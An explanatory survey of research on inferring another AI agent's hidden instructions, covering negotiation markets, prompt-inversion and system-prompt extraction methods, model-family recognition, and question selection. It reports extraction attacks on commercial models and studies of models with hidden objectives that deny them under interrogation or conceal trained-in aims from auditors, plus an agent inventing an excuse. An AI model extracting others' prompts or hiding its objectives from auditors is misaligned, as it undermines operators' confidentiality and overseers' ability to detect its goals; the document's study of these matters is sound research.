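# How well language models infer another agent's hidden instructions

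## Hidden instructions and what it means to infer them

People who build on language models use "agent" to mean a model that holds conversations or takes actions on somebody's behalf. Its operator usually gives it a system prompt, a text that sets its role, rules and aims and that outsiders normally cannot see. When two agents interact, each therefore has instructions that the other cannot read. Researchers in computer security, game playing, negotiation and AI auditing have each studied part of the question of how well one agent can infer the other's instructions just by watching and questioning it.

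Suppose a buyer uses an AI agent to buy a bicycle. The agent's system prompt sets a ceiling of $400, states a preference for fast delivery, and orders the agent to keep the ceiling secret. The shop also uses an agent. Its owner may have told it never to give a discount, or to push the extended warranty on everyone who asks about a price, or nothing in particular, and the buyer's agent cannot see which. A hidden instruction is a directive in an agent's context (the text the model has in front of it) that shapes the agent's behaviour but is not visible to the other party. The agent that tries to infer the instruction is the prober, and the agent under study is the target. Here the prober has chat-only access, meaning that it can send messages and read replies but cannot see the target's internals or training data. If the buyer's agent knew that the shop would never give a discount, it could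 stop haggling and ask for free delivery instead. The shop's agent would likewise benefit from knowing about the $400 ceiling, which is the buyer's reservation value, the highest price the buyer will accept.

Small markets of this kind already exist. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, turned the interviews into custom system prompts, and let the agents trade. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One participant wanted to come across as nice and not as a haggler, another wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and these wishes went into their own agents' prompts. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on the same situation. Each buyer agent has a maximum price, each seller agent has a minimum, and both put weights on terms such as delivery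 speed or the length of a lease, all hidden from the other agent.

### What there is to recover

"Working out the shop's instructions" could mean at least four things, and the experiments differ in which one they measure.

Inferring hidden instructions could mean recovering the wording of the system prompt, as near to verbatim as possible. Security researchers mostly focus on this, because a good prompt has commercial value and a thief can run it on another model. Sometimes a direct request is enough. *Just Ask* (2026) began by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, for its system prompt, and the agent returned 6,973 tokens (words or pieces of words).

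A haggling buyer has little use for the exact words of the other side's instructions, but knowing the aim behind them would help. In one task from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has to book flights for visitors to a conference, and its system prompt also orders it to book only with American Airlines, though those flights cost far more. An observer who concludes that the agent favours American Airlines whatever the price has inferred the aim without seeing the prompt.

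But an aim doesn't determine what the target will do next. Two shops may both want to protect their margins, yet one refuses every discount while the other agrees to one at the third request. To choose a next move, a negotiator needs to know the rule that maps situations to the shop's actions. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer such a rule. The model observes a hidden game-playing program in action and must write a program that makes the same moves. In BattleSnake, a game in which snakes compete for food on a grid, OpenAI's GPT-5 hypothesized that its target discards unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when there is a tie. This counts as a rule because it gives a definite move for any board.

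An agent can also try to infer which model the target runs on. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models a response by another model and had them pick its family (GPT, Claude, Llama and so on) from a list. The model's identity is not an instruction, but knowing it may help a negotiator more than knowing the instructions. Anthropic ran its market four times, twice with a stronger Claude model alone and twice with a mix of that model and a weaker one. Among items that sold in at least two runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, whereas instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books and the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, also found that the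 model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both markets used Claude models and relied on colleagues' goodwill, so this finding may not hold where more money is at stake or the models are closer in strength.

Success on one of these does not carry over to the others. Someone who has the full text of a prompt still has to guess how faithfully the model follows it. In Li and colleagues' tasks, agents with a hidden objective completed it in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task.

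### Instructions, trained-in aims, and confessions

A trained-in aim is a tendency that a model acquired in training and that no text in its context states. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such aims for *AuditBench*. They trained copies of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned from example conversations that displayed the behaviour, others from invented documents that described it. The system prompt identifies the model only as "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", a fictitious product, so a prober that extracted the whole prompt would learn nothing about the behaviour.

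An instruction and an aim learned in training can produce the same behaviour. A shop agent that keeps bringing up the warranty may have been told to, or it may have picked up the habit in training. A buyer can predict the agent without knowing which, but an auditor needs to know because deleting a line from the prompt removes an instruction but not a trained-in aim. Some behaviours also have no aim behind them. In Project Deal, one agent excused a late reply with a made-up story about moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into the role of a human chatting online. A prober that looks for an instruction behind every odd remark will infer some that do not exist.

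It also matters how the prober gets its answer. The target may disclose its instructions, as Claude Code did. Disclosure takes little effort to obtain, but it may be false. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective, told it to keep the objective confidential, let it carry out the task, and then "interrogated" it, their term for systematically questioning a model about itself after the task. Without further training, it denied having a hidden objective every time. The prober may instead infer the instructions from behaviour it merely observes, such as which flights the agent booked or which offers it turned down. Or it may ask questions whose answers would differ under different instructions, and infer the instructions from the replies. For example, a target that denies having orders to sell warranties may still suggest one when asked, "What would you suggest I spend my last $50 on?"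 Similarly, the AuditBench models rarely admitted their behaviours after being trained not to, but those trained to flatter kept flattering in ordinary replies, where an investigating agent reliably noticed it.

An experiment on disclosure therefore tests something different from an experiment on inference. A high rate of confessions mostly reflects how poorly the target keeps secrets rather than how well the prober reasons.

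### Bayes' rule in the shop

Inference from evidence has a standard arithmetic. The prober lists the candidate instructions and gives each a starting probability, the prior. For every observation it asks how probable that observation would be if the candidate were the true one, which is the likelihood. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the probability of candidate i after evidence e:

P(i | e) = P(i) × P(e | i) / (the sum of P(j) × P(e | j) over all candidates j)

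The division only makes the posteriors add up to one. Suppose the shop's agent has one of four instructions, equally likely at the outset: never discount, discount up to 10%, push the warranty, or nothing special. The buyer's agent asks for a discount, and the shop's agent refuses, then brings up the warranty without being asked. The likelihoods in the table are invented but meant to be plausible. An agent that may discount up to 10% will often refuse the first request, so its refusal gets 0.6.

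| Instruction | Prior | Likelihood of refusal | After the refusal | Likelihood of raising the warranty | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never discount | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Discount up to 10% | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Push the warranty | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Nothing special | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The priors are equal, so they cancel, and each row needs only the product of its two likelihoods. These products are 0.095, 0.06, 0.36 and 0.025, which add up to 0.54, so the probability of "push the warranty" is 0.36 divided by 0.54, or 0.67. "Never discount" was well ahead after the refusal, but the remark about the warranty is nine times as likely under "push the warranty" as under any rival, which is enough to put "push the warranty" ahead.

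The 0.67 depends at least as much on the prober's knowledge of how ordinary shop agents behave as on anything this agent did. If shop agents in general like to mention warranties, so that the three 0.1s should have been 0.5s, the same two observations make "never discount" the most probable instruction at 0.38, with "push the warranty" at 0.29. The multiplication also assumes that the two observations are independent once the instruction is fixed, which fails if the agent mentions the warranty as a consolation whenever it refuses something. An instruction missing from the list, such as "give discounts to people but not to agents", stays at zero however much evidence supports it.

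Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, applied the same calculation to a small grid world where a human and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four gems. The human says something like "Can you pass me the blue key?", and an observer infers which gem they want. The model starts with equal priors over the four gems. A planning algorithm, which assumes that the pair mostly takes efficient routes, gives the likelihood of each move, and an early language model, GPT-3 Curie, gives the likelihood of the sentence. The resulting probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with human participants' guesses, and the spoken instruction made the inference faster and more certain.

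That is encouraging, but the speaker in the grid world wants her partner to understand. A shop agent told to hide its interest in warranties would wait for a natural opening to bring them up, and the 0.9 in the table would fall towards 0.1. Bayes' rule would still apply, but the evidence would be weaker. A language model acting as prober may not calculate anything like this, but its conclusions can still be compared with what the evidence supports under Bayes' rule.

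### When no amount of watching is enough

Sometimes the available evidence cannot distinguish between two instructions. If the shop's agent has recommended the cheapest bicycle in every recorded conversation, and that bicycle has always been blue, then "sell the cheapest" and "sell the blue one" make every observation equally likely. Each update multiplies the probabilities of both instructions by the same number, so their ratio stays at its prior value however many conversations are observed. If a red bicycle then becomes cheaper than the blue one, a single recommendation will show which of the two instructions the agent is following.

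Theorists discuss this problem in terms of identifiability. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers a hidden reward function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and a mapping f from each reward function to the behaviour it produces. The learner sees only f(R*), the behaviour produced by the true reward R*. At best, it can find some R with f(R) = f(R*), and it cannot tell apart two reward functions that produce the same behaviour. The same limit applies to the instructions in the shop example. A prober that can ask questions can test further by asking about a stock where the cheapest bicycle is not blue. Expected information gain measures how good such a question is, as the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that the answer should bring.

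When two instructions predict the same behaviour, the ambiguity matters only if conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. An observer has complete statistics on how patients fare under each treatment, and the AI knows these effects correctly. Two different internal models of the disease fit the statistics perfectly. Every patient then starts on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the good level. Under the first model, treatment 1 now succeeds in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 0 succeeds in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%. The AI's choice will therefore depend on which model it has internalised, and the observer can't tell which from the records.

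However, Bellot and colleagues use the recorded frequencies to derive bounds on how much better the AI must think one option is than another. In the example, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the new situation is between −0.4 and +0.8. Because that range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Roughly speaking, the range narrows when the new condition was already common in the records, sometimes enough to exclude an option. The bounds assume that the agent understands the effects of its actions in the familiar setting and picks the one it considers best. A language model working in a shop may satisfy neither assumption, in which case the observer has more candidates to consider.

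In practice the problem is more often one of degree, because instructions affect some answers much more than others. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, gave standard test questions to four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus) under three system prompts: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same broad domain. They converted the responses into vectors that represent meaning and measured how much of the variation in similarity the choice of prompt explained. The average was 24.4%, a large share. It was 42.9% on school mathematics problems, where prompts lead to different styles of working, but only 1.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with fixed correct answers. Likewise, a buyer's agent that asks how much the bicycle weighs will get much the same answer whatever the shop's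 instructions are.

In Project Deal's live trading, some instructions would have been much easier to infer than others. One participant asked for an agent that talks like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", which anyone could have inferred from its first message. An instruction to bargain hard would have been very difficult to infer from the final prices alone. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had named in their interviews. The rest was not statistically significant, though a study with 69 participants could have missed a small effect. To infer the instruction, someone would have needed to read the conversations.

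### How researchers keep score

To score a prober, the experimenter has to know the real instruction, aim or strategy (the ground truth). The kind of recovery they want to measure determines what they compare with it.

When the goal is to recover a prompt's wording, researchers compare the reconstruction with the original text. *PTP* (2026), a study of prompt reconstruction, lists the usual measures. Exact match checks whether the two texts are identical. BLEU counts the short sequences of words they share, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed), and token F1 balances the share of recovered words that are correct against the share of original words recovered. Cosine similarity compares vectors that represent each text's meaning, so paraphrases score well. These measures can give very different results for the same reconstruction.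 In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), an older extraction method aimed at Llama 2 Chat recovered no prompts exactly but averaged 25 out of 100 on token F1. The paper omits cosine similarity because it tends to be very high and so no longer separates good methods from bad.

Worse, a text that means the opposite can score highly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One "reconstruction" keeps the words but inserts a refusal before each step, while another states the task correctly in different words. The reversed version scores 84 on ROUGE-L and the faithful one 27. The reversed version also scores higher on BertScore, which is meant to capture meaning,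 by 97 to 87. Li and colleagues therefore prioritise similarity between whole sentences over shared words, and add a measure that checks whether the original's structural keywords, such as the agent's identity and the limits on its behaviour, appear in the reconstruction. Besides fidelity, the field's term for how similar the texts are, they use the common measure of functionality, which is how similarly a model behaves when it runs under each text.

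When the hidden instruction is an aim, researchers usually have a judge model decide whether it was inferred correctly. In AuditBench, the investigating agent ends with ten guesses, and a second language model decides whether any of them captures the true behaviour. *Spilling the Beans* splits each hidden objective into three details and counts a detail if it turns up in at least half of ten interrogations. Researchers use a judge because it can overlook differences in wording, but they still have to decide how vague a guess may be. Requiring only one correct guess in ten is generous compared with requiring a detail to appear in at least half of the interrogations.

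RevengeBench scores probers without a judge. It runs the reconstructed program on situations that the hidden one faced and measures how far apart their actions are on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a much smaller difference than folding. The main score is the fraction by which the prober reduced this distance compared with a simple starter program. A prober can score well without being able to put the target's aim into words. As with the blue bicycle, it can also score well with the wrong rule if that rule and the right one produce the same actions in every test situation.

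Payoff is the most practical score and the hardest to interpret, because an agent can score low either by misjudging what the other side wants or by judging correctly and then bargaining poorly. Liu and colleagues rate agents by the value of the deals they reach. The best of the five models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 42.3 out of 100, but the total doesn't show which problem it had. Psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others, have the same ambiguity, so some researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting the other agent) from functional theory of mind (adapting to it).

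So figures from different experiments here cannot be compared, even when they share a name such as F1. The F1 of 25 out of 100 above measures word overlap. Choi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.37 for GPT models that recognise their own family from solutions to mathematics problems, where the answer comes from a short list and random guessing already scores above zero. Li, Phuong and Tan report an F1 of 0.98 for detecting whether GPT-4.1 has a hidden objective, after training it to admit its mistakes, but that score does not measure whether the objective was identified.

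## Recovering a prompt's wording and recognising the model behind it

Researchers have measured in some detail how well a prober can reconstruct the text of a system prompt and how well it can tell which family of models the target belongs to. Both abilities are useful and easy to mistake for inferring the target's aims, but a prober can do either without working out those aims.

### The text that best explains the outputs

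Prompt inversion means recovering a hidden text from what a model wrote after reading it. A language model f turns a prompt x into a probability distribution over replies, P_f(y | x). Inversion starts from the replies y1 to yN and looks for the text x with the highest value of

P(x) × P_f(y1 | x) × … × P_f(yN | x)

where P(x) is how probable the text was to begin with. (If the replies answer questions, each factor also depends on the question, which the prober knows.) This is Bayes' rule from the bicycle shop again, except that the candidates are now all the texts anyone could write instead of four instructions.

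*PTP* defines a looser goal, counting any prompt as a solution if its replies would lie within a chosen distance of the observed reply. Many prompts can meet that condition. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to the reply "2".

Nobody can score every possible prompt, so researchers usually train a second model, called an inverter, on pairs of prompts and outputs to guess the prompt from the output. Output2prompt (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) used ordinary text replies, about 64 for each hidden prompt, and tended to recover a prompt's meaning but not its exact words.

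Inverters do much better when they have access to output probabilities. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the reply contains only the selected token. A shop agent instructed to push warranties and one with no instructions may both begin with "Sorry", even though they assign quite different probabilities to other words.

The difficulty is the amount of data. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so each step yields that many numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* gets around this with some algebra. The model computes all its probabilities from a much shorter vector h, its hidden state, which in GPT-3.5 Turbo has an estimated 4,600 entries. Every token i has a fixed vector w_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(w_i · h). For any two tokens, then,

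log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Each difference is a linear equation in h, so about 4,600 independent equations carry the same information as the full list of probabilities. The method, called PILS, uses the space this saves to give its inverter data from many successive steps, because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later in the reply.

PILS exactly recovered 24% of short instructions to Llama 2 Chat with a single step and 51% with 64 steps, while the best earlier method had recovered 23%. PILS did less well on Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 33%, perhaps because the model's developers had put more work into safety and instruction-following.

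Someone who can only chat with a model can't see its probabilities. Ye and colleagues' method, Inv2A, works from text replies instead, but it also needs a copy of the target model's weights. It trains an encoder to convert the replies into vectors, which the target model then turns back into a prompt. Ye and colleagues tested it on user prompts and on 500 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real custom chatbots, with eight replies for each system prompt.

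The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model. The PILS figures come from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, and the rest come from Ye and colleagues, who re-ran output2prompt on their own data. The test sets differ, so only rows with the same hidden text are strictly comparable.

| Method | What it sees | Hidden text | Exact recovery |
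|---|---|---|---|
| PILS | Probabilities | Short instructions | 51.1% |
| PILS | Probabilities | Requests for code | 60.5% |
| PILS | Probabilities | Open-ended requests to an assistant | 13.0% |
| Inv2A | One text reply, model weights | User prompts from eight datasets | 10.4% |
| Output2prompt | One text reply | User prompts from eight datasets | 4.0% |
| Inv2A | Eight text replies, model weights | System prompts | 0.4% |
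| Output2prompt | Eight text replies | System prompts | 0.0% |

So from text alone, exact recovery of a system prompt almost never happened: 0.4% is two prompts out of 500. The meaning survived much better. When GPT-4o judged the reconstructed system prompts, Inv2A scored 94.2 out of 100 and output2prompt 79.2. (Cosine similarity barely separated them, at 92.8 and 91.4.)

One baseline in the same experiment is closer to what one agent could do to another. Ye and colleagues showed GPT-4o four examples of outputs with their prompts and asked it to reconstruct the other prompts. It had no access to the weights and, unlike the inverters, had not trained on 15,000 prompts. It recovered no system prompt exactly, but the judge, also GPT-4o, gave it a score of 72.8. This suggests that a general-purpose model can often get the gist, but these prompts mostly set up a role, a tone and a field of knowledge,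 which show in every reply. The experiment is weak evidence of how well a model could infer an instruction that the target is trying to hide.

*PTP* needs only one reply from the target model, and no access to its weights or probabilities. Its inverter learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can write backwards from a reply to the prompt. On prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens to a small Qwen model, its token F1 was 64 out of 100, against 21 for the best version of output2prompt. The reconstructed prompts also led the target to give similar replies, which is the right check under the looser definition. When the replies came from Llama 2 Chat instead, token F1 fell to 12 while cosine similarity stayed at 84, so the inverter again recovered the topic but lost the wording. These figures are for short user prompts and should not be expected to hold for a long system prompt.

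Reconstructing a prompt is a different skill from working out the aim behind it. An inverter learns which texts tend to come before which replies, so it would reconstruct a pointless prompt as easily as a purposeful one.

### Forty-one models, and what counted as success

A prober can also try to get the target to state its prompt. In *Just Ask*, a coding agent made up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models, including GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adapted its requests to what had worked on each. By the study's own measure, the agent recovered a system prompt from all 41 models, and from 33 of them with a single request. The results date from January 2026.

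The researchers did not have the real prompts of most of these models, so they counted an extraction as a success if the model's answers agreed with each other. They measured the cosine similarity between repeated answers to the same kind of request, and between answers to different kinds, and required an average of at least 0.7. The headline success rate depends on that threshold. It would be 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80, and only 46% at 0.85.

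The measure is based on the idea that a model which makes up a prompt will make up a different one each time. But a consistent answer doesn't necessarily come from a prompt.

A model can also give the same answer every time because it is describing how its developers trained it. Most assistants, when asked about their rules, will say that they try to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm, and two such descriptions will be similar whether or not there is a system prompt. By the study's own classification, 68% of the recovered texts contained little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines like these. Another 29% had detailed rules, and one model, xAI's Grok, gave actual prompt text.

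For most of the 41 models, *Just Ask* does not show that a system prompt existed. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one programming interface. Developers who use such an interface normally supply the system prompt themselves, and if they don't, there may be none. Twenty-nine of the models were open-weight models or community variants of them, which a hosting company can run without adding any instructions.

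Some details in the study fit this reading. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document, and the researchers still scored it as a success. Eleven models named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 attributed itself to StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on how the agent asked. A model reading its identity from a system prompt would be unlikely to vary its answer like this. *Just Ask* attributes the wrong answers to training data that contained other models' outputs, which is plausible. If so, at least this part of the "extracted prompt" came from training.

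### Checks against known prompts

The evidence is much better where the real text is available for comparison. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the extracted version had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. For one of Claude Code's subagents (helper agents with their own prompts), the similarity was 0.94 to a text that other people had recovered from the software package. The scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding tools with public source code. Extraction can evidently recover much of a product's system prompt when it has one.

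The researchers also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, and take this as support for using consistency when the true prompt is unknown. But they measured the correlation only in conversations where a prompt existed, and did not test a model with an empty system prompt. If that model's answers also agreed at 0.7 or more, agreement would be no evidence that a prompt exists.

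In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, simply asking for the prompt produced text with a similarity of 0.80 to the original, however many times the agent repeated the request. The full method scored 0.76 with three attempts and 0.89 with ten. This suggests that most of the result came from the target answering direct requests, and that adaptive questioning added a modest amount once the agent had enough attempts.

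*Just Ask* then tested two defences on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Without a defence, the extracted texts had an average similarity of 0.719 to the prompts. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced this to 0.676 (by 6.0%), although the figure for Claude rose slightly. A longer instruction that described common extraction techniques reduced the average to 0.587 (by 18.4%).

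These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers built the "known" prompts from what the same models had said about themselves in the earlier extractions. A model could therefore score well by describing itself as usual, without disclosing anything from its context. The study concludes that no defence gave complete protection, since similarity stayed above 0.5, but some of that similarity may come from ordinary self-description. Prompts containing a secret the model could not have guessed would make a cleaner test. The researchers tried this in earlier designs, using made-up keys and tokens, but dropped it partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract".

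*Just Ask* supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. Several real products disclosed the substance of their prompts to a persistent agent, but it is unclear whether the other models disclosed hidden instructions or just described themselves.

### Recognising the model

A prober that cannot get the prompt may still recognise the model. Choi and colleagues call this interlocutor awareness, the ability to identify a conversation partner and its characteristics. They tested nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families, the newest from April 2025. Each model answered 100 items from each of six datasets, which covered mathematics, code, news summaries, chat, politics and moral questions. Each model then guessed the family behind the answers of all nine models, or chose "Cannot Identify".

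The models seemed very good at recognising work from their own family, which Choi and colleagues describe as strong identification within the family. GPT-4o mini, for instance, correctly labelled 95% of its own mathematics solutions and 94% of those by o4-mini, a model in the same family.

Much of the models' advantage in recognising their own family is probably a habit of naming it. Their scores are close to what they would get by giving that answer every time. Two of the nine targets are GPT models, so a GPT model that always answered "GPT" would catch all of them (a recall of 1) and be right in two cases out of nine (a precision of 2/9). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 4/11, or 0.36. In the score tables of Choi and colleagues, GPT models scored between 0.34 and 0.38 on their own family, and Llama models between 0.33 and 0.38. Mistral has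 only one model in the set, so always answering "Mistral" would give 0.20, and it scored between 0.16 and 0.21. In one example, Llama 3.3 attributed a summary by Claude to Llama because it was concise and formal.

Shuffling the order of the options made little difference, which rules out a preference for a particular letter but not for a particular name.

Models were worse at recognising other families, which is the more telling test. Those with stronger reasoning did somewhat better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average F1 of 0.18 on other families, against 0.12 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. DeepSeek R1 also showed some ability, recognising roughly half of Claude's mathematics solutions. Models mostly failed to identify exact versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the correct version in 0% to 26% of cases, depending on the target.

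Familiarity with the target seems to help. Accuracy was 33.8% for targets released before the prober's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, and 14.9% for targets released later. Random guessing among the six options would give about 17%. Choi and colleagues infer that a prober recognises models whose outputs were in its training data. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two groups also had a different mix of probers. Going by the release dates and known cutoffs, only the Claude and DeepSeek models and o4-mini could have seen outputs from any of the targets in training, and Claude and DeepSeek were the best at recognising other families anyway.

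The finding is a problem for a prober in a live market, where the other agent may well run on a model newer than the prober's training data. Choi and colleagues point out that a web search could supply descriptions of newer models, but they did not test whether that helps.

In a conversational test, the prober chatted with the target for up to three turns, without asking outright what it was, and then guessed which model it was. Most probers improved with more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. Asking outright can also give wrong answers, since eleven models in *Just Ask* named the wrong developer.

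### What changes when the prober knows the model

Choi and colleagues tested whether it helps a model to know which model it is working with. One model, the sender, had to explain a mathematics problem without giving the answer, and another, the solver, had to solve it from the explanation alone. The sender was told either the solver's name or only that it was "another agent".

Naming the solver raised accuracy by up to 10% for weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. It hardly helped strong solvers such as DeepSeek R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well either way. Judging from the examples, one reason for the gains may be that o4-mini gave more detail and came close to giving away the answer when it knew it was writing for the Mistral model. It may have adapted to a weak solver largely by doing more of the solving itself.

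In a less cooperative setting, most models also wrote answers that a judge model preferred more often when they knew which model was judging. But when models tried to get a target to break its safety rules, knowing the target's name made no clear difference.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the partner's identity, so no model had to recognise its partner before adapting to it. The experiments therefore show how useful correct knowledge of the identity is, but not how often a prober would have it.

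A leaked system prompt would be more useful to the buyer's agent in the bicycle shop. If the prompt includes "never give a discount", the agent can read the instruction directly, without needing theory of mind. It would still have to check that the prompt is genuine and that the shop's agent follows it.

Recognising the model family gives the buyer a better idea of how the shop's agent behaves by default. If the buyer's agent knows that this family brings up warranties without being told to, it should treat a remark about warranties as weaker evidence of a hidden instruction. But the shop's owner can write any instruction for any model, so the family alone cannot show whether the agent has been told to refuse discounts.

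## Choosing questions that separate the possibilities

A buyer's agent usually has to ask questions to find out whether the shop gives discounts. Some questions help far more than others, and we can use information theory to estimate the difference before anyone answers.

### Measuring a question in bits

Suppose the shop's agent may have any combination of three orders: refuse discounts, push the warranty, and favour the shop's own brand. That makes eight possible sets of instructions, which the buyer's agent considers equally likely. It asks yes/no questions, and for now the shop's agent answers truthfully.

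Entropy measures the buyer's uncertainty. If candidate i has probability p_i, then

H = −(the sum of p_i × log2 p_i over all candidates)

For N equally likely candidates this is log2 N, so eight candidates give 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give an equivalent form:

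gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the instruction is known

So a good question is one whose answer the prober can't predict now, but could predict if it knew the instruction.

The question "Have you been told to refuse discounts?" splits the eight candidates into two groups of four. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the question yields 1 bit. The answer to "Have you been given all three orders?" is "yes" for only one candidate. A "yes" has a one in eight chance and gains 3 bits because it identifies that candidate, while a "no" leaves seven candidates and gains only 0.19 bits. The average gain is 0.54 bits.

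Three balanced questions always identify the instruction among eight candidates. Asking about the candidates one by one takes between one and seven questions, because seven failures leave only one candidate. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8, or about 4.4.

Random lies reduce the information each question yields. If the shop's agent lies at random 20% of the time, a "yes" to the balanced question leaves four candidates at a probability of 0.2 each and the other four at 0.05 each. The entropy is then 2.72 bits, so the question yields only 0.28 bits. Asking about a single candidate yields 0.13 bits. The buyer's agent would need at least eleven balanced questions to collect 3 bits, and it would never be completely certain. If the shop's agent lied half the time, its answers would give no information, but if it always lied and the buyer's agent knew this, they would be as useful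 as honest ones.

*Re-Search* (2026), a study of a questioning game, proves that T answers, each with A possible values, carry at most T × log2 A bits about the hidden item, even if the answers are noisy and each question depends on earlier answers. Twenty yes/no answers can therefore distinguish at most about a million possibilities. That can be enough to identify an aim from a shortlist, but it is far too few to recover the exact wording of a long system prompt. An open question such as "What should I add to my order?" has many more possible answers, so the limit is higher, though the reply may carry much less information than the limit allows. In a game, a prober can design a test opponent instead of asking a verbal question, and watch how the target plays against it.

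Some bits of information are more useful than others. A buyer who will refuse the warranty regardless gains a full bit by asking about it, but can't use the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate how much better its best action would be, on average, once it had the answer, and ask only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

This rule was tested on guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases, worth 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, when each question deducted 0.01 to 0.05 points, the rule beat the best tuned alternative, such as asking a fixed number of questions, by 0.34 to 1.36 points. When each question deducted 0.20 points, the best policy was never to ask, which scored zero, but the rule still asked questions and lost 0.96 points. It may have asked too many because it relies on the model's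 own probability estimates, which were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

### How well models play twenty questions

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) used Guess My City, a version of twenty questions in which one model tried to identify a hidden city by asking up to 30 yes/no questions. A second model answered truthfully, and a third crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out. The hidden city was one of the 40 most populous in the world, so the starting uncertainty was 5.32 bits. The table gives the results for small open models that could not see the list of remaining cities. Each model played 120 games, and "reasoning" means that it wrote out its thinking before each question.

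| Model | Reasoning | Games won | Average turns | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | No | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | Yes | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 |

Reasoning greatly improved the Qwen models' performance, but it's not clear that poor questions were the main problem without it. Over a whole game, Qwen3 8B without reasoning gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits. On average, the answers it received narrowed the field to one or two cities, yet it almost never named the right one. Its gain per turn was low partly because games continued to the turn limit after most of the narrowing was done. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the model to avoid questions that reveal the target, even though it could win only by naming the city.

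When the models could see the remaining cities, they gained 0.42 to 0.78 bits of information per turn, and every model except Qwen3 8B without reasoning won all its games. Much of the difficulty is therefore keeping track of what is still possible.

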